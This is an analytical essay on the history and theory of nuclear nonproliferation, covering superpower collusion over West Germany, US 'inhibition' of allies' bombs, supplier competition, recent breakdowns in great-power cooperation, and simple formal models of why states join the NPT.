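West Germany was the hardest country to fit into a nonproliferation treaty. It had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory, but Soviet troops stood across a border it did not accept, and its safety depended on American willingness to fight a nuclear war on its behalf. During the 1950s the United States responded to such worries by stationing nuclear weapons in Europe for allied forces to use in wartime, with the warheads in American custody. A US congressional committee inspected the bases in 1960 and found that American control over some of the weapons had become dangerously weak.

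The United States next proposed the Multilateral Force, a fleet of ships carrying nuclear missiles, with crews from several NATO countries. Washington would keep a veto over firing. American officials hoped the fleet would give West Germans a say in nuclear defence and remove the temptation to build a bomb of their own. Soviet officials saw it as a first step towards a German bomb.

The American draft treaty of August 1965 did not rule out the fleet, but the Soviet draft, published in September, would have denied non-nuclear states any share in the ownership, control or use of nuclear weapons, even through an alliance.

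President Lyndon Johnson had already lost interest in the fleet, which few allies other than West Germany wanted. In the autumn of 1966 his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, and Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, worked out a compromise. Article I would forbid nuclear-weapon states to transfer weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever". This ruled out a jointly owned fleet, but the article would not mention American weapons kept under American control on allied soil. Washington told its allies in a written interpretation that such deployments were legal, and in 1967 showed the interpretation to Soviet officials, who did not challenge it.

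To reach agreement, the United States gave up the fleet and the Soviet Union tolerated American warheads in West Germany. NATO created a Nuclear Planning Group, where West German ministers could discuss nuclear strategy without sharing ownership of the weapons. On 24 August 1967 the superpowers presented identical drafts to the disarmament conference in Geneva. They left the article on inspections blank because they had not yet settled how the IAEA would work alongside Western Europe's own inspectors.

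The superpowers could persuade their allies to accept the treaty partly because each protected its own. The Carnegie Endowment (2010) observes that many non-nuclear states could do without the bomb if they were certain that their own superpower would defend them against the other. West Germany signed in November 1969, under a new chancellor, Willy Brandt, and completed ratification in 1975.

### Unruly allies or the fear of war

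Nuti accepts that the superpowers colluded once they had agreed on Article I, but he disagrees about why they began. He attributes the change to strategic parity, as the Soviet Union gradually built a nuclear force comparable to America's.

While the Soviet Union could barely reach American territory, Washington could risk sharing nuclear weapons to strengthen NATO. Once Soviet missiles could destroy American cities, a war that an ally started or widened might kill millions of Americans. The Berlin and Cuban crises of 1961 and 1962 made this danger vivid and central control over nuclear weapons urgent. Pierre Gallois, a French air force general, had foreseen that the United States would then put avoiding war ahead of its allies' wishes. On Nuti's account, nonproliferation was partly a product of the superpowers' earlier decision to stabilise the Cold War in Europe.

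He also thinks that Moscow's main worry was Germany all along. The historian Balazs Szalontai found that a Soviet diplomat at the UN had said the treaty was directed against West Germany. The diplomat thought an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension, but a West German one could lead to a third world war. Moscow disliked India's criticism of the treaty in 1967 and 1968 mainly because it might encourage West Germany to resist it too. When India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, the Soviet Union did not criticise it. West Germany had signed the treaty by then, and a nuclear-armed India might help to balance China.

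In terms of the game above, Coe and Vaynman think *a*, the trouble allies cause, went up. Nuti thinks *b*, the benefit of arming them, went down, and that for Moscow the harm *r* from a German bomb was enormous. Any of these changes could make a deal possible, and all of them happened within a few years of each other, so we can't tell from the treaty's date which explanation is right.

The evidence on the Soviet side favours Nuti. In July 1963 John F. Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest, although China was by then his most unruly ally. The evidence on the American side is more mixed, since Washington kept promoting the shared fleet for two years after it had supposedly learned from the Cuban crisis to centralise control.

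The disagreement affects when great powers might collude again. If they colluded because their allies were troublesome, they could do so again in any period, since they will always have allies that might defy them. If instead they colluded because they shared a fear of war over Germany, they might need another fear as strong.

### The Kalahari warning of 1977

On 6 August 1977 a Soviet diplomat in Washington delivered a message from the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, asking President Jimmy Carter to help stop a South African nuclear test. A Soviet satellite had photographed what looked like preparations for one in the Kalahari Desert. American intelligence soon confirmed the finding. The United States, Britain, France and West Germany pressed South Africa not to test, and France had particular leverage because it was building the country's first nuclear power station. On 23 August Carter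 announced that South Africa had promised not to test.

The episode is a clear example of collusion, in which one superpower spotted the danger and the rival superpower and its allies had the influence to deal with it. The collusion only partly succeeded. South Africa abandoned the site but kept enriching uranium and built six bombs, which it dismantled before joining the NPT in 1991.

Moscow also sacrificed nothing by exposing South Africa's nuclear test site. South Africa was an enemy of the African movements that the Soviet Union armed, and the exposure embarrassed the West. Opposing India's nuclear test three years earlier would have been harder, because India was a friend, and the Soviet Union kept quiet. Better evidence of Soviet commitment to nonproliferation comes from cases where Moscow restrained countries that depended on it. It generally required its East European allies to send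 back the spent fuel from their Soviet-built reactors, which could have yielded plutonium. It also made North Korea's accession to the NPT in 1985 a condition for supplying power reactors.

### Competing suppliers

Coe and Vaynman concentrate on governments that want the bomb, while the political scientist Eliza Gheorghe looks at the firms and governments that sell the means to make it. Gheorghe's *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019) divides the trade into buyers, suppliers and "thwarters", the great powers that try to limit what the suppliers sell.

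Suppliers compete for a few large contracts, and each fears that a rival will offer better terms. A buyer that wants a bomb, or the ability to make one quickly, can exploit this by asking for fewer inspections or for technology that separates plutonium. More suppliers give the buyer more opportunities to play them off against one another. Gheorghe calculates that a buyer choosing four of ten suppliers at a time can arrange 210 different contests. Even a buyer that negotiates with only one company benefits, because the company knows it has competitors.

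By her count, the market contributed to some degree to the nuclear weapons programmes of eight states: the Soviet Union, France, China, Israel, India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. Thwarters can close this route by restricting sensitive sales and attaching safeguards to the rest. She expects them to succeed most often when there is one great power, less often when there are two, and least often when there are several. When there are two, thwarters achieve less as the rivalry between the two powers intensifies.

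The numbers of new nuclear states fit her theory at first sight:

| Period | Gheorghe's description | States that acquired the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–74 | Two great powers, intense rivalry | 7 |
| 1975–90 | Two great powers, better relations | 2 |
| 1991–2014 | One great power | 1, while one gave it up |

But the first seven include the United States and the Soviet Union, which nobody could have stopped. Excluding them, one new nuclear state emerged every six years in the early period and every eight in the late Cold War, a modest difference. The countries with the strongest motives and the best laboratories may also simply have built nuclear weapons first.

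Gheorghe's theory better explains particular sales. In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil reactors along with enrichment and reprocessing plants. Brazil had not signed the NPT, and West Germany maintained that the treaty allowed the deal. The United States pushed hard against it. According to Vaynman's review in the forum by Gavin and colleagues, other European governments shared West Germany's resentment but failed to unite against the American pressure. West Germany never formally cancelled the contract, but the deal slowed and was never completed.

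The United States and the Soviet Union were also aligned on the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The Soviet Union supported it early and was more cooperative than America's West European allies, which competed with the United States for nuclear exports. Kissinger complained that these allies had been the "most troublesome" participants.

### Whose friends get policed

If great powers collude, their friends should expect more pressure than neutral countries should. As Lake's bargain implies, a patron can threaten to withdraw its protection, and a state without that protection has less to lose. West Germany, for example, had far more to lose by displeasing the United States than India did.

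This leverage disappears when the patron needs the client more than the client needs the patron. Pakistan reached that position after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. In the reviews by Maddux and Macdonald, the historian Hal Brands quotes Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, as saying that Washington still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being". Nuti found that both superpowers behaved this way, giving nonproliferation priority only when nothing more urgent was happening.

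A rival's tolerance of a client's bomb depends mostly on the bomb's likely target. Moscow could not accept a West German bomb, which would have been aimed at the Soviet Union, but it could tolerate an Indian one because the likely target was China. None of the three holdout states built its weapons mainly to deter either superpower, which probably helps explain why Washington and Moscow kept cooperating on nonproliferation while all three armed. A bomb in Japan, South Korea or Poland would be aimed directly at China or Russia, so the rivals would find an American exception for any of them much harder to accept than past exceptions.

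An exception that both superpowers tolerate can still do harm. The theory assumes that most states abstain because they expect their neighbours to abstain, and a neighbour may care about a bomb that neither superpower minds, as Pakistan did about India's.

### Three powers

Coe and Vaynman's theory is about two superpowers, and it is unclear how it applies to the United States, Russia and China. Julia Macdonald, another of the reviewers, asked whether China would want to collude as the Soviet Union did. Gibbons and Herzog have also raised the possibility that the treaty succeeded because of the conditions of its time.

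Adding a third power can give all of them more reason to keep the deal. If each had one client and the numbers stayed the same, a complete breakdown would leave every power with −5 instead of −2, because each would face two hostile nuclear-armed clients. The deal is harder to sustain when a client has more than one possible patron. If China cuts off North Korea's trade and Russia supplies the goods instead, China loses its influence and North Korea keeps its programme. Pakistan had already benefited from having two patrons. By most accounts, China, then still outside the NPT, gave it a bomb design and enriched uranium in the early 1980s, while Washington ignored it.

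The three powers did cooperate after the Cold War. Between 2006 and 2017 the Security Council repeatedly imposed sanctions on North Korea by unanimous votes. In 2015 the United States, Russia, China and three European countries agreed limits on Iran's nuclear programme. They wrote a "snapback" clause into the accompanying UN resolution so that no permanent member could veto the return of old sanctions if Iran broke the agreement.

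This cooperation has since broken down. *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (Petrovics, 2026), a brief for the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, traces the breakdown to actions by all three powers. The United States abandoned the Iran agreement in 2018 and bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Russia came to rely on North Korean and Iranian arms after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and began to share technology with both countries. From 2018, China called for relief from the sanctions on North Korea, and its imports of Iranian oil have more than doubled from their pre-2020 level.

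The change is plain in the Security Council. In May 2022 Russia and China vetoed new sanctions on North Korea. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that investigated breaches of existing sanctions, while China abstained and the other 13 members voted in favour. The panel closed at the end of April. The sanctions remain in force, but the Council no longer has its own investigators to report violations, which would include Russia's purchases of North Korean arms. When Britain, France and Germany used the snapback clause against Iran in September 2025, Russia and China refused to recognise the result.

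New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had suspended its participation in 2023 but later offered to keep to the limits for another year, and Petrovics had urged Washington to accept. The expiry is weaker evidence that nuclear cooperation is over than the end of the North Korea panel, though many people treat it as proof. The superpowers agreed on the NPT four years before they had any treaty limiting their own long-range missiles, so they can evidently restrain third countries without restraining themselves. The end of the panel is stronger evidence because it involved one great power actively shielding a third country that had broken the rules.

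Petrovics argues that all three powers would still gain from cooperation. If Russia and China allow the system to fail, they may face new nuclear forces in nearby countries friendly to the United States. She adds that earlier agreements often came at times of great hostility. In *Working with the Adversary*, a study of past cooperation, McDonnell (2023) calls the near-term prospects "very dim" but sees no reason to assume they will stay that way.

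Hostility between great powers is a poor guide on its own to whether they will collude, however. In 1967, during the Cold War, neither superpower depended on a country that was seeking the bomb. Russia has since needed North Korean shells for its war in Ukraine, so it has an unusually strong reason to indulge its client. That could change when the war ends. It is easier to imagine China's position shifting, since it has little use for North Korean weapons and much to fear from a nuclear-armed Japan.

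American leverage is shrinking too. Bell (2023) expects Washington to have to "pay more" for future nonproliferation deals. Some Americans now want to let selected friendly countries build the bomb instead. Dalton (2026) considers it wishful thinking that nuclear weapons would solve these countries' security problems, and complains that supporters seldom deal seriously with the consequences. An article in War on the Rocks describes two. A nuclear-armed friend can drag its patron into a crisis, much as the superpowers feared in Coe and Vaynman's account. Russia, China or North Korea might also attack an American ally before it finished its first weapon, which could force the United States into the war that the alliance exists to prevent.

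## Inhibition: restraining friends as well as enemies

The United States was denying the bomb to its friends before it had a nuclear-armed rival to collude with. British scientists helped build the first atomic weapons during the Second World War, and American leaders promised that the cooperation would continue. Congress ended it in 1946, three years before the first Soviet test. *The End of Inhibition* (Anderson, Bell and Tretter, 2023) cites the break with Britain as early evidence that keeping nuclear weapons from friends as well as enemies has been a central aim of American strategy for more than seven decades.

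The historian Francis Gavin named the policy inhibition, which *Strategies of Inhibition* (Gavin, 2015) defines as slowing, halting and reversing the spread of nuclear weapons and, where that fails, limiting the consequences. Most histories explain American strategy after 1945 by two aims, containing the Soviet Union and opening other countries to trade and liberal politics. Gavin adds inhibition as a third, and thinks Washington pursued it independently of the other two. A West German bomb might have helped to contain the Soviet Union, but Washington opposed it. In his words, the United States applied the policy to "friend and foe alike". If he is right, the United States tolerated the Israeli and Pakistani bombs after a general policy of inhibition had failed, and not as a policy of arming friends.

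### Safety and freedom of action

Many scholars would have expected the United States to worry little about its allies getting nuclear weapons. In *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019), Gavin compares the US record with the views of what he calls the nuclear-revolution school, which holds that a country with a few nuclear weapons that can survive a first attack is almost impossible to conquer. Kenneth Waltz, one of the school's more extreme members, thought that nuclear weapons "make alliances obsolete" and that Washington could not stop a frightened country from building them. On that view, a West German or Japanese bomb would have spared the United States the cost of defending those countries and the danger of fighting a nuclear war for them.

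Gavin gives two reasons why American leaders did not see it that way. They wanted to protect the United States from nuclear attack, and each new arsenal added another government that could launch one. They also wanted freedom of action abroad. Nuclear-armed enemies could limit that freedom, as Craig and Ruzicka argued, and so could unruly allies. The fear of attack applies mostly to enemies, since West Germany was never likely to attack the United States, so freedom of action must explain most of the pressure on friends.

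Both motives are self-interested. In a passage on Iran that Maddux and Macdonald reprint, Gavin denies that the Iranian government's ideology or regional ambitions are the main reason the United States opposes an Iranian bomb. He also denies that Washington acts to supply public goods, although other countries may benefit. Lake, by contrast, argues that a dominant state supplies order in exchange for obedience. If Gavin is right, a country that feels safer because its neighbours have no bomb benefits from a by-product of American policy, and Washington could stop providing it without breaking any bargain.

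### Treaties, threats and promises

Gavin sorts the American tools into legal, coercive and assurance strategies, which Washington used singly or together.

The legal strategies include treaties and norms. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Underground tests remained legal but were harder to carry out, and American officials hoped the difficulty would discourage other countries from seeking nuclear weapons. West Germany signed within weeks, while France and China refused. India also signed, and its 1974 test complied with the treaty because it was underground.

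Coercive strategies range from sanctions to preventive attack, and Washington threatened friends as well as enemies. Taiwan, which relied on the United States for weapons and reactor fuel, promised in 1976 to give up separating plutonium, but its secret work continued. In January 1988 a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist, Chang Hsien-yi, defected to the United States with evidence of the work, and Washington made Taiwan shut down the research reactor that could have supplied the plutonium.

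Assurance means giving a country less reason to want a bomb, through alliances, arms sales and American troops on its soil. The most demanding case was West Berlin, which *Rethinking the Bomb* describes as indefensible, 100 miles inside enemy territory and of no strategic value. The United States still risked a global war to protect it, because otherwise West Germans would have doubted any other American promise.

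Gavin thinks the need to reassure allies also shaped the American arsenal. A small force would have been enough to deter an attack on the United States, but an ally may doubt that an American president would use nuclear weapons on its behalf if the Soviet Union could destroy American cities in return. A promise to defend an ally is easier to believe if American weapons can destroy many Soviet missiles before they are launched, so the United States spent heavily on accurate missiles and on tracking Soviet submarines. Such weapons are most useful when fired first, which gives the other side a reason to fire early in a crisis. The analysts Glenn Kent and David Thaler looked for an "optimum instability", with enough fear of an American first strike to prevent a crisis but not so much that a crisis would get out of control.

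The tools can also work against one another. Anderson and colleagues note that an alliance may reassure the ally but alarm the ally's enemy, which then has more reason to build a bomb. Help with civilian nuclear power gives Washington leverage over a country's programme, but the country also learns skills it could use to make weapons.

The list is so long that Gavin's theory is hard to test. In the reviews by Maddux and Macdonald, Macdonald points out that it includes civilian nuclear help and the stationing of nuclear weapons on allied soil, and she wonders which policies would fall outside it. If giving an ally access to nuclear weapons and denying it access both count as inhibition, almost nothing Washington did could be evidence against the theory. Nuti adds that nuclear sharing in the 1950s, whatever its purpose, made West Europeans more interested in the bomb. The theory is easiest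 to test where an ally wanted its own weapon and Washington had something to lose by objecting.

### After a programme succeeds

American officials had long accepted that they might not be able to stop the spread of nuclear weapons completely. Harold Stassen, President Dwight Eisenhower's adviser on disarmament, said at a meeting in February 1956 that the priority was to "prevent, retard, or minimize" other countries' nuclear weapons programmes, according to a record found by Roehrlich.

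Scholars most often cite Israel, South Africa and Pakistan, all friendly to Washington, as exceptions to this policy. Rabinowitz and Miller (2015), in *Keeping the bombs in the basement*, re-examined these cases using declassified documents and interviews, and found that the United States tried to stop all three programmes, even where this complicated other aims. When it realised it had failed, it negotiated deals with each government that were meant to prevent nuclear tests, public declarations, the assembly of finished weapons, or transfers of nuclear material to other states.

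An open nuclear test can humiliate a neighbour and put its leaders under pressure to respond. It also shows that the patron who was supposed to prevent the test failed. A government that keeps quiet about its weapons spares both some of this trouble, even if everyone suspects it has them.

| Country | Effort to stop the programme | Later bargain | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | American visits to the Dimona reactor, 1961–69 | No test and no declaration, agreed between Nixon and the Israeli prime minister Golda Meir in 1969 | No declaration, but a suspected test in 1979 |
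| South Africa | Cut-off of reactor fuel in the mid-1970s, pressure over the Kalahari site in 1977 | No test, early 1980s | No test, and no declaration until it had dismantled its bombs |
| Pakistan | Pressure on France to cancel a plutonium plant, cut-off of aid in 1979 | No test, early 1980s | First test in 1998, two weeks after India's |

The record on testing is fairly good, though a double flash that an American satellite detected over the southern oceans in September 1979 may have been a nuclear test. A panel of scientists appointed by the Carter administration thought it was probably not a nuclear explosion, but many intelligence analysts disagreed and suspected Israel. The record on transfers is much worse, because the network run by the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

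American pressure may not have been the main reason for the silence. Israel had its own reasons to avoid provoking Arab governments and their Soviet patron, and Pakistan needed American arms. The bargains also benefited these governments. Israel's deal limited the consequences of its bomb but also made the bomb safer to keep, because after 1969 Washington stopped inspecting Dimona and pressing Israel to join the NPT.

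Macdonald accepts that the United States went further with these three countries than scholars had thought, but she suspects it would have gone further still if the countries had been less useful. In 1968, for instance, it agreed to sell F-4 fighter jets to Israel without requiring Israel to sign the treaty.

### Three tests of even-handedness

An American guarantee may not be enough to stop an ally from seeking nuclear weapons, even though it reduces the ally's need for them. Gerzhoy's *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* reaches this conclusion from a study of West Germany between 1954 and 1969. Allies in serious danger are the most likely to worry that their protector will fail them, so Washington may also have to threaten to abandon an ally that seeks the bomb.

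The United States applied such pressure in 1963, after France and West Germany signed a treaty of friendship that January. American officials feared the treaty might lead to nuclear cooperation outside NATO, and they warned West German leaders that siding with France could mean losing American protection. When the West German parliament ratified the treaty, it added a preamble affirming the country's ties to the United States and NATO.

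A rough calculation, simpler than Gerzhoy's argument, shows when such a threat should work. Suppose an ally gains *v* from having its own bomb and loses *d* if the United States withdraws its protection. It thinks the chance of losing that protection is *q* if it builds the bomb and *r* if it does not. It will abstain when

(*q* − *r*) × *d* > *v*.

With *v* = 4, *d* = 10, *q* = 0.6 and *r* = 0.1, the left side is 5 and the ally does not build a bomb. If the ally comes to believe there is a 30 per cent chance that the Americans will leave anyway, the left side falls to 3 and the ally builds one. In practice *v* would probably rise too, because a bomb is worth more to a country that may have to defend itself alone.

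Pauly (2025) argues in *The Art of Coercion* that a threat works only if the target believes it can avoid the punishment by giving in, and that steps that make a threat more credible can weaken that belief. He counts at least 21 occasions on which states have threatened sanctions or force to uphold the nonproliferation regime, and examines four targets that were not allies of the states threatening them: South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran. An Iranian leader may reasonably suspect that Washington wants to overthrow his government whatever he does about uranium, whereas West German leaders knew that the United States much preferred to stay in their country. Threats against friends can therefore work better than threats against enemies, even when they are quieter.

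Gerzhoy's evidence comes from one particularly exposed country. Lanoszka (2018), in *Atomic assurance*, looks at West Germany, Japan and South Korea and gives American threats much less credit. He finds it easier to keep an ally from starting a nuclear programme than to stop one already under way. American troops stationed nearby do much to make a guarantee believable. This partly answers Brands, who asked, about Gavin's work, how much of the restraint came from the American promise and how much from the soldiers behind it. Once an ally has started, Lanoszka thinks its economic or technological dependence on the United States matters most. West Germany depended on Washington in all these ways, so it is hard to say which kind of pressure was decisive.

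Sanctions allow a comparison across many more countries. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Nicholas Miller acknowledges that since the late 1970s, when Congress made the threat of sanctions credible by writing it into law, they have not stopped programmes already under way. He argues that they have had more success as a deterrent, because governments with much to lose decide not to start a programme. Washington therefore ends up punishing only the countries that care least about punishment.

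Suppose 20 governments are tempted to build a bomb, and 16 of them rely on American trade and protection. A credible threat of sanctions keeps those 16 from starting. The other four go ahead, suffer sanctions and refuse to give in. The record would show that sanctions failed all four times they were imposed, although the threat of them had prevented 16 programmes.

Miller tested the idea with global statistics from 1950 to 2000, a new data set of American sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. States that depended more on the United States became less likely to seek nuclear weapons once the threat was credible. This supports Gavin, because dependent states are usually friends. But the United States also protects its friends, which gives them another reason to abstain, and the two reasons are hard to separate statistically.

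*Force or Friendship?* (2014), by another political scientist, Matthew Kroenig, uses evidence from 1945 to 2000 to compare two explanations of why great powers oppose some nuclear programmes more than others. One is that they resist their enemies' programmes and tolerate their friends'. The other is that they resist any programme in a country where they could otherwise use force, because a bomb there would take that option away. Kroenig found some support for both, but military reach explained great powers' opposition significantly better than friendship did.

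His result fits the freedom of action that Gavin stresses. The United States can send forces almost anywhere, so it has had reason to oppose new nuclear states almost everywhere. France had no such reach in the Middle East after the failed Suez expedition of 1956, and it helped Israel build the Dimona reactor. The Soviet Union's early nuclear help to China fits less well, since Soviet forces could easily cross the Chinese border.

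The three studies support the view that Washington generally opposed its friends acquiring nuclear weapons, but they provide less evidence of how much it would sacrifice to stop them. The United States may oppose two governments' nuclear programs but bomb one and send the other only a written protest.

### Pakistan and the war in Afghanistan

Pakistan is the best test of what Washington would sacrifice for nonproliferation, because within a few weeks Washington had much more to lose by opposing Pakistan's nuclear programme. Documents in the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010) show that the Carter administration had pressed Pakistan's military ruler, Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, to abandon the programme, without success. Soviet troops then invaded neighbouring Afghanistan at the end of December 1979.

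About two weeks later, on 8 January 1980, Harold Brown was speaking to the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping in Beijing when he made the remark Brands quotes about setting aside the American objection. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Brown said the purpose was to strengthen Pakistan against the Soviet Union and that the administration would ask Congress to amend the law on military assistance.

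Deng called this "a very good approach". He thought a Pakistani bomb would be a waste of money, but he understood Pakistan's argument that India had exploded a device and the world had hardly complained. He hoped the Americans would stop mentioning the programme.

Nuti's finding that nonproliferation gave way to more urgent aims is a serious problem for Gavin, and for Rabinowitz and Miller. Nuti prefers Rabinowitz's earlier book to the article with Miller, which he thinks makes American policy look too consistent. The book drew sharper differences between presidents. In it, Rabinowitz, like Gibbons, describes Nixon and Reagan as laxer, and Carter as more reluctant to make exceptions.

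Defenders of the inhibition argument can reply that American tolerance had conditions. Later in the same conversation, Brown told Deng that the United States would keep opposing Pakistan's nuclear development while providing aid. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, describes documents in which American officials hoped a security relationship would eventually persuade Pakistan to do without nuclear weapons. In July 1982 the Reagan administration sent Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to confront Zia in secret. The Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program* records that American intelligence had found Pakistani agents buying weapons-related technology abroad, and that Walters called the evidence "incontrovertible".

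The visit is weaker evidence for this reply than it first appears. American officials were worried partly because publicity about the purchases could endanger aid to Pakistan, which they needed for the war in Afghanistan. Washington waived its own sanctions to keep the aid flowing while Pakistan continued to enrich uranium, then cut it off in 1990, after Soviet troops had left. This timing supports Nuti's argument. In practice, Pakistan could keep its programme if it avoided an open test and did not embarrass Washington. Those were still restrictions, but Washington demanded much more of South Korea and Taiwan.

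### Letting allies build the bomb

Recent American proposals to let selected friends build the bomb would abandon inhibition for those countries. In *America's Allies Should Go Nuclear* (2025), the political scientists Moritz Graefrath and Mark Raymond proposed that Washington encourage Canada, Germany and Japan to acquire nuclear weapons. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group that favours strong nuclear forces, published an essay on German nuclear independence from Washington in a collection on alliances and deterrence. As a presidential candidate in 2016, Donald Trump suggested that Japan and South Korea might be better off with their own bombs.

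Proposals alone are weak evidence against Gavin's claim, because Waltz and the French general Gallois made similar ones during the Cold War and American governments ignored them. Changes in what Washington permits are better evidence, and the most important has come in South Korea.

In April 2023, after South Korean leaders had spoken openly about acquiring the bomb, the United States and South Korea issued the Washington Declaration. The United States promised more consultation on nuclear planning and more visible deployments of its forces, and South Korea reaffirmed that it would stay non-nuclear. Anderson and colleagues see this as inhibition by assurance, with the United States offering more than before to keep an ally from arming. In November 2025 the White House went further, approving South Korea's plan for nuclear-powered submarines and backing a process that would lead to the country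 enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel for peaceful purposes. American officials had tried since the 1970s to keep South Korea from acquiring enrichment and reprocessing technology, because it would shorten the path to a weapon. The decision relaxes US restraints on South Korea but does not give it permission to build a bomb.

In March 2025 Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, told parliament that the country should explore options involving nuclear weapons and was discussing nuclear protection with France. A few days later the president, Andrzej Duda, called on the United States to station warheads in Poland. Weapons that stay under American or French control would fit the older policy of reassuring an ally so that it does not build its own. Germany has fewer options because it renounced nuclear weapons again in the 1990 treaty that permitted its reunification.

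Washington may also still oppose its allies getting the bomb but no longer be able to prevent it. Anderson and colleagues cite a count by Miller and Tristan Volpe of foreign-built power reactors whose construction had begun since 2000. Of the 33, the United States had supplied four, and Russia and China 19. In 2014 Washington wanted Vietnam to make a binding promise not to enrich uranium, but settled for a statement of intent because Japan and Russia were willing to sell reactors with fewer conditions. Commenting on the growing use of sanctions, Miller (2019) worried that sanctions too might lose their value as a nonproliferation tool, and suggested ways to preserve it.

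The threat of abandonment has the opposite problem from sanctions, because allies now find it too easy to believe that the United States might leave. In the calculation above, *r* has risen, so the threat has less effect even if Washington makes it more forcefully. A president who questions an alliance's value to make the ally pay more for its defence may therefore give up some of the influence that kept the ally non-nuclear.

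Gavin's two motives suggest that American policy would be more likely to change if the United States planned to withdraw from East Asia. It would then lose less by letting its old allies arm, although it would still worry about accidents and where the weapons might end up. If it planned to keep using force there, it would still have reason to fear being drawn into a war by a nuclear-armed South Korea. Unlike Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, South Korea ratified it in 1975, so it would have to leave the treaty or break it to build nuclear weapons, whatever Washington decided.

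## Universal treaty, club and exclusion

The United States has relied on troops, nuclear guarantees and threats to keep South Korea in the NPT. Senegal's membership required almost nothing from the United States, and no American president has been willing to give India what it wanted in return for joining. Great powers that hope to stop a weapon from spreading have to decide whether to offer every country the same terms and what to do about the countries that refuse.

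States can create a universal regime, such as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), that is open to all states and sets the same terms for every member of a legal class. They can also form a club regime, such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), in which a limited group chooses its members and sets terms for outsiders.

### The NPT and the NSG compared

A universal treaty takes less negotiation than a set of bilateral deals. Thompson and Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, calculate that 100 countries bargaining in pairs would need 4,950 negotiations, while a treaty needs one. But if a treaty offers every country the same reward, that reward must be large enough to attract the most reluctant country its founders want to include, so the others get more than they would have accepted. Thompson and Verdier call this excess the "member surplus". They expect the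 common duties in such a treaty to be light, because heavier duties would raise the reward that reluctant countries require, and every other member would receive the increase too.

A club is easier to set up, but its members lose sales, some more than others. According to Verdier, the United States, Canada and Australia controlled most of the uranium supply in the late 1970s, while France, West Germany, Switzerland and Belgium were willing to build enrichment and reprocessing plants for foreign customers. The Europeans would have lost contracts under stricter rules on such plants, while the uranium sellers would have lost very little.

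The NSG at first moved much faster than the NPT. Seven exporters agreed on guidelines about a year and a half after India's 1974 test. The NPT opened for signature in 1968, but *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions* (Kaplow 2014) reports that 51 countries joined only in the 1990s. Inspections were also slow to follow membership. A new member is supposed to have a safeguards agreement in force within 18 months, but only 55 per cent of members had one in 1995, and 87 per cent in 2010, though many of those without one had little or no nuclear material to inspect. The suppliers lost their speed advantage once they fell out with one another, and they left their list of controlled goods unchanged for thirteen years while the technology advanced.

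The NPT's review conferences and the Nuclear Suppliers Group both need consensus for their main decisions, which is harder to reach among 191 parties than among 48. The review conferences last agreed on a final document in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that the 2026 conference failed to agree even after negotiators deleted a reference to Iran's non-compliance, all concern about North Korea's programme, and a call for Russia and the United States to negotiate a successor to New START.

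The treaty has a stronger claim to legitimacy than the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) because every party chose to join it, even though its terms are unequal. A country that buys a reactor under the NSG's conditions may never have had a vote on them. The NSG has partly addressed this complaint by growing from seven members to 48, but each new member can also block decisions.

The club's main advantage is its leverage over outsiders. The NPT could not bind India, but exporters could refuse to sell India what it wanted. This leverage lasts only while the members control most of the market, and it is weak against a country that can make the equipment itself.

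Verdier sees the two as parts of one regime. The treaty sets the common terms, the superpowers add private deals for countries that want more, and the exporters make it harder for countries to stay outside.

### What a country has to be paid

Verdier's model treats the nuclear powers as a buyer and every other country as a seller of its right to build the bomb. He starts with two neighbouring rivals, and five quantities matter to each of them:

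- *z*, the intensity of the rivalry, which is what a country gains by being the only one of the two with the bomb, and loses if only its rival has it
- *c*, the cost of building the bomb
- *d*, the sanction on a country that refuses to join the treaty
- *s*, the sanction on a member caught cheating
- *q*, the chance that a cheat escapes detection

If one country arms alone, it gets *z* − *c* and its rival gets −*z*. If both arm, neither gains an advantage and each loses *c*. If neither arms, both get zero. As long as *z* is larger than *c*, this is a prisoner's dilemma, like the superpowers' choice over policing their clients.

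The nuclear powers offer a reward, *a*, for joining the treaty and keeping to it. Suppose the rival has already joined. A country that joins and abstains gets *a*, while one that stays out and arms gets *z* − *c* − *d*. The smallest reward that will bring it in is therefore

*a* = *z* − *c* − *d*.

With *z* = 6, *c* = 1 and *d* = 2, the country needs a reward of 3 to join. Each extra unit of sanction reduces the required reward by one unit. If the right-hand side is zero or negative, the country will join without a reward. Verdier's example is Saint Lucia, which would stay non-nuclear even if it had to pay to do so.

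A country could also join, take the reward and build a bomb in secret. It then gains *z* − *c*, keeps the reward with probability *q*, and suffers *s* with probability 1 − *q*. To remove the temptation, the nuclear powers need a sanction of

*s* = *d* + *q*(*z* − *c*)/(1 − *q*).

For the same country, *s* must be 3.25 if one cheat in five escapes detection, and 7 if half of them do. A harsher sanction on outsiders also requires a harsher one on cheats, because a country that joined mainly to avoid punishment has less reward to lose.

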